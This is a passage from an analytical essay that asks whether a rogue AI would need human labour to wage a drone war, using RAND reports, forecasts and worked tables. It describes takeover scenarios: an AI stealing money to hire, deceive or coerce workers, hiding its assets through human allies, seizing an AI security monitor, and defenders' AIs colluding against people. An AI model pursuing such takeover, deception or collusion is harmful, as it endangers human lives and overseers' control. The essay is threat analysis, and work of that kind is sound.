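Large numbers are a more practical objection. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine how AI could change several contests, including the one between quantity and quality. They advise the US military to use AI to exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the report's example, in which 950 cheap robotic fighters beat 300 excellent ones, even though each of the 300 is nine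 times as lethal.

The result follows from the Lanchester square law, a model of battles in which every surviving machine can fire at any opponent. A force with *N* machines of quality *q* has a fighting strength of

*q* × *N*².

The excellent fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheap ones have 950², or 902,500. By the same equations, about 300 of the cheap fighters survive. The 950 cheap fighters could also cost less in total than the 300 excellent ones. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, and at that ratio 950 cheap fighters would cost as much as about 200 excellent ones.

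Under the square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so an AI adversary could make up for ageing designs with a less than proportional increase in machines. In the earlier illustration, where a weapon's success rate halves every eight weeks, each machine is 9.5 times less effective after half a year without redesign. About three times as many machines would offset that.

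However, the law fits aircraft that survive and fire again. A drone that flies into its target can attack only once, so offsetting the decline would take the full 9.5 times as many. Building the extra drones would also bring back the need for manual labor. People can use large numbers of drones too. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) suggest that masses of cheap uncrewed systems could help the United States defeat an opponent with larger forces.

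The RAND analysis of hiding and finding supports the premise that machines lose their effectiveness over time. ScienceBlog reports that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, and that cheap decoys and false signals can keep a much better-equipped searcher uncertain. An AI adversary would therefore learn about many new countermeasures only when its machines encountered them. It would still need some version of the whole adaptation cycle, however quickly it could think.

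### Caretakers today, robots later

Law wrote his essay days after Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, which used drones hidden in trucks and had taken 18 months to prepare. He imagines an AI taking over much of the planning and paperwork and then flying the drones as one swarm, but he doubts it could do without people. Robots can do delicate assembly, but people first have to set up the production line. Stored drones need regular checks because batteries swell and cheap airframes warp. Somebody also has to install the antennas and other equipment for a link that resists jamming. Law still warns against betting that a machine won't find an unexpected way around these problems.

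Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly conclude that AI can improve how armed groups plan attacks but does not remove the physical barriers to carrying them out. They find that war zones have so far been a source of human skill, including practice in avoiding countermeasures, rather than of AI knowledge.

An AI adversary would depend on people for much more than drones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that AI systems need electricity from power plants that people run and spare parts that people make. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably not survive. But surviving indefinitely is much harder than fighting for a year. During a war, an AI adversary could use existing power plants and stocks of chips, so it would need people for fewer jobs than this argument suggests.

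An AI adversary could also use robots that people had built before the conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how industry might eventually run without human labour. People would build the first capable robots, perhaps to AI designs and under AI management. Those robots would help make more robots, chips and power plants, until machines could expand the whole industrial base by themselves. Growth would be fairly gradual at first and then speed up.

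Their estimates of the speed vary widely. A new high-tech factory or power plant takes one to three years to build. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them were doing so, their number would double about every two and a half years. Robots might multiply faster. A $100,000 robot that worked five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year could bring in $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months.

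MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world now makes perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year. The next table shows how long annual output would take to reach much larger numbers at three constant growth rates.

| Output doubles every | Time to 1 million robots a year | Time to 1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 17 years | 42 years |
| 1 year | 7 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 8 years |

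In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether this growth has really begun, which is one of their main disagreements. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI capabilities, and Lee is a technology journalist. She thinks the robots' main weakness is their software, which AI progress should fix. He thinks their hands are also too clumsy and their parts wear out too soon. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a worker. Lee gives the example of a small delivery robot that worked well on pavements six years ago but still hasn't spread everywhere.

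Cotra and Lee debated when AI could sustain itself and expand without any human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's middle estimate is 50 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* describes some of what full independence would involve, including chip factories, refined silicon, machine tools, robot parts, energy, roads and bridges.

For now, the premise that an AI would need human hands holds up well. It could weaken without any hostile act by an AI, because companies have a strong profit motive to automate physical work. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested considering a ban on robots that can do what only humans do now, partly to keep computers dependent on people. Such a ban would give up much of the robots' economic benefit, and the reader conceded that rogue nations might build them anyway.

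### Paid, deceived, coerced or allied

An AI adversary could recruit people to do the physical work that robots couldn't. Cotra and Lee both think an AI could direct people through wearable cameras and earpieces long before robots could do all the work. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee expected it to take far more, possibly tens of millions, because the small jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles worldwide.

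A drone war would need fewer people than a whole economy, and many of them could be beginners, as in Ukraine's drone workshops. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of an interview with the AI forecaster, describes a superintelligent AI coaching untrained workers through construction jobs over their phones. Such coaching would help most with assembly and repair. The AI would still need good information from the site, and the worker would still have to be there.

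The simplest way for an AI to get human help is to pay for it. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply to Vermeer by the Existential Risk Observatory, says an AI could steal money online and hire people for whatever it needed. Sellers don't always question their buyers, as the Chinese trade in drone modems shows.

Purchases leave traces, though, and investigators followed Russia's modems and antennas back to Chinese companies. Russia still gets the parts. China has its own reasons to let that trade continue, whereas few governments would knowingly supply an AI at war with people, but they would first have to recognise the buyer. Karnofsky expects an AI's property to belong officially to human allies, which would make it hard for the authorities to find. He also thinks an AI might strike a deal with a government.

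Deception has already worked in a real attack. The drivers who took Ukraine's drones to the Russian airbases thought they were delivering wooden cabins, according to reports cited by Law. But each driver had to be fooled for only one job. Redesign has to go on for months, and workers who keep changing drones during an open war will wonder who is using them. Deception therefore works better for preparing a first attack than for the work that follows. An AI could hide the purpose of their work longer from people who only made a circuit board or a battery.

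Threats can keep people at work much longer. Most Dutch railway staff kept working for more than four years under German occupation. When about 30,000 of them went on strike in September 1944, Germany had to bring in its own railway workers to keep military trains moving. An AI adversary could not replace strikers this way unless it had enough robots or loyal allies.

Workers can also do the job badly on purpose. A weak solder joint may pass a test on the bench and fail in flight, and an AI would have trouble telling sabotage from ordinary wear. Using cameras and testing every drone would catch some of it but take time. Allies who believed the AI's promises would be more dependable than people working under threat, so recruiting even a few could matter a great deal.

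Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece. A personal essay, *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, argues that refusing to work will lose its force once AI makes human labour unnecessary. The two views are compatible. Refusal is powerful only while the AI still needs the workers, and people might not agree to refuse until it no longer does.

The weakest of the four premises is that an AI couldn't get human help. Armies, criminals and occupiers have all got help from people who didn't share their goals. A more defensible claim is that human help would be slower and less reliable than the AI's own robots, and would give the AI's opponents more chances to interfere.

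### A war of two weeks and a war of one year

Slow or unreliable human help matters only if the war lasts long enough for the AI's weapons to become less effective. Suppose again that they succeed 60 per cent of the time at the start. The next table shows their average success over a war of two weeks and one of a year, for defenders who adapt quickly, moderately or slowly. In the last column, the AI has enough human help to redesign its weapons every four weeks.

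| Success halves every | Two-week war | One-year war, no redesign | One-year war, redesign every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 43% | 3% | 32% |
| 8 weeks | 55% | 13% | 51% |
| 26 weeks | 58% | 32% | 57% |

Over two weeks, a lack of human helpers wouldn't reduce the AI's success, because its first redesign wouldn't be due yet. Over a year against moderately quick defenders, it would reduce the AI's average success by about three quarters. If the AI attacked at a constant rate, half of that year's successes would come in the first eight weeks. An AI without reliable help would therefore have a strong reason to seek a quick victory.

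The Existential Risk Observatory argues that a quick victory is realistic because a conqueror doesn't have to kill most of its opponents. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* cites the bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million. The Netherlands then surrendered. The death toll excludes people killed in the fighting before the bombing. The Netherlands was also one small country in a much larger war, which Germany lost five years later. To win as quickly everywhere, an AI would need many governments to surrender at about the same time.

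The war in Ukraine is a reason not to count on a quick victory. Russia planned for a short campaign in 2022 and is still fighting. Ukraine's surprise attack on the Russian airbases didn't end the war either. An AI with control of many countries' weapons could do much more damage in its first attack than either army. That makes a quick victory possible, but not necessarily likely.

An AI adversary's chances would also depend on how many machines were ready when the war began. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, said in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, that combat might eventually become too fast for people to control. He expects large cooperating swarms to arrive over several decades, partly because armies are cautious about handing over control. Cyberwarfare is already closer to machine speed because it needs no factories.

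An AI could also gain time by disrupting the defenders. Ukraine's redesign work depends on electricity, internet connections and parts from abroad. If an attack on these raised the halving time from 8 weeks to 26, the AI's average success rate over a year without any redesign of its own would rise from 13 to 32 per cent. If the defenders couldn't adapt at all, the rate would stay at 60 per cent and the AI wouldn't need to redesign anything.

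Russia has attacked Ukraine's power supply and factories for years without stopping Ukrainian engineers, which suggests that total disruption is difficult. But Ukraine's suppliers in China and Europe were safe from Russian missiles, and a worldwide attack might leave no supplier safe. The AI's computers would need electricity too, so it couldn't destroy the power supply everywhere unless it had a protected source of its own.

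An AI adversary might still depend on people after winning. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks. By then, people would find it much harder to refuse to work, because the AI would have no armed opponent left to take advantage of their refusal.

### Defenders who also use AI

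Nothing in the table depends on the defenders having their own AI, but they almost certainly would. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, relies on this when he argues that fears of a rogue AI are overstated. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments like his from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two of LeCun's premises are that breakthroughs always produce countermeasures and that new AI techniques spread too quickly for one actor to keep a decisive lead. He also expects personal AI assistants to block hostile AIs' attempts to persuade people, much as a filter blocks spam. That would make it harder for an AI adversary to recruit helpers.

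Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee lasting control of a superintelligence, replies in effect that people might not get a second chance. Koçak and colleagues find that he and LeCun differ mainly on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The war in Ukraine offers evidence about recovery, but only from failures that leave the defenders able to fight. Both armies have lost the use of important weapons many times and recovered, but neither has suffered a defeat that ended its ability to redesign anything.

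Karnofsky has a different objection to relying on friendly AI. The defenders' own systems might change sides if the AIs cooperated with each other and shared goals that conflicted with human ones. In that case, having many AI companies and governments would not create a balance of power.

Defenders could face trouble even without such a conspiracy. RAND expects AI to favour cyber defence by helping programmers write code with fewer weaknesses. But ScienceBlog explains that an attacker who took over an AI security monitor would gain access to the whole network. Scharre worries that attackers will be more willing than defenders to use unpredictable AI tools. Kempkey and colleagues say that wartime pressure could lead people to deploy AI they can't adequately control, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

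If the defenders' AI stayed loyal, it would cancel much of the adversary's advantage in design, and the defenders would also have factories, drivers and soldiers to put a fix to use. If they had to switch it off, they would still have human engineers. In the earlier example of a fix that needs a new part, working without AI would add about 13 days. An AI adversary with no people or robots to do physical work could finish the design but might never get the part.
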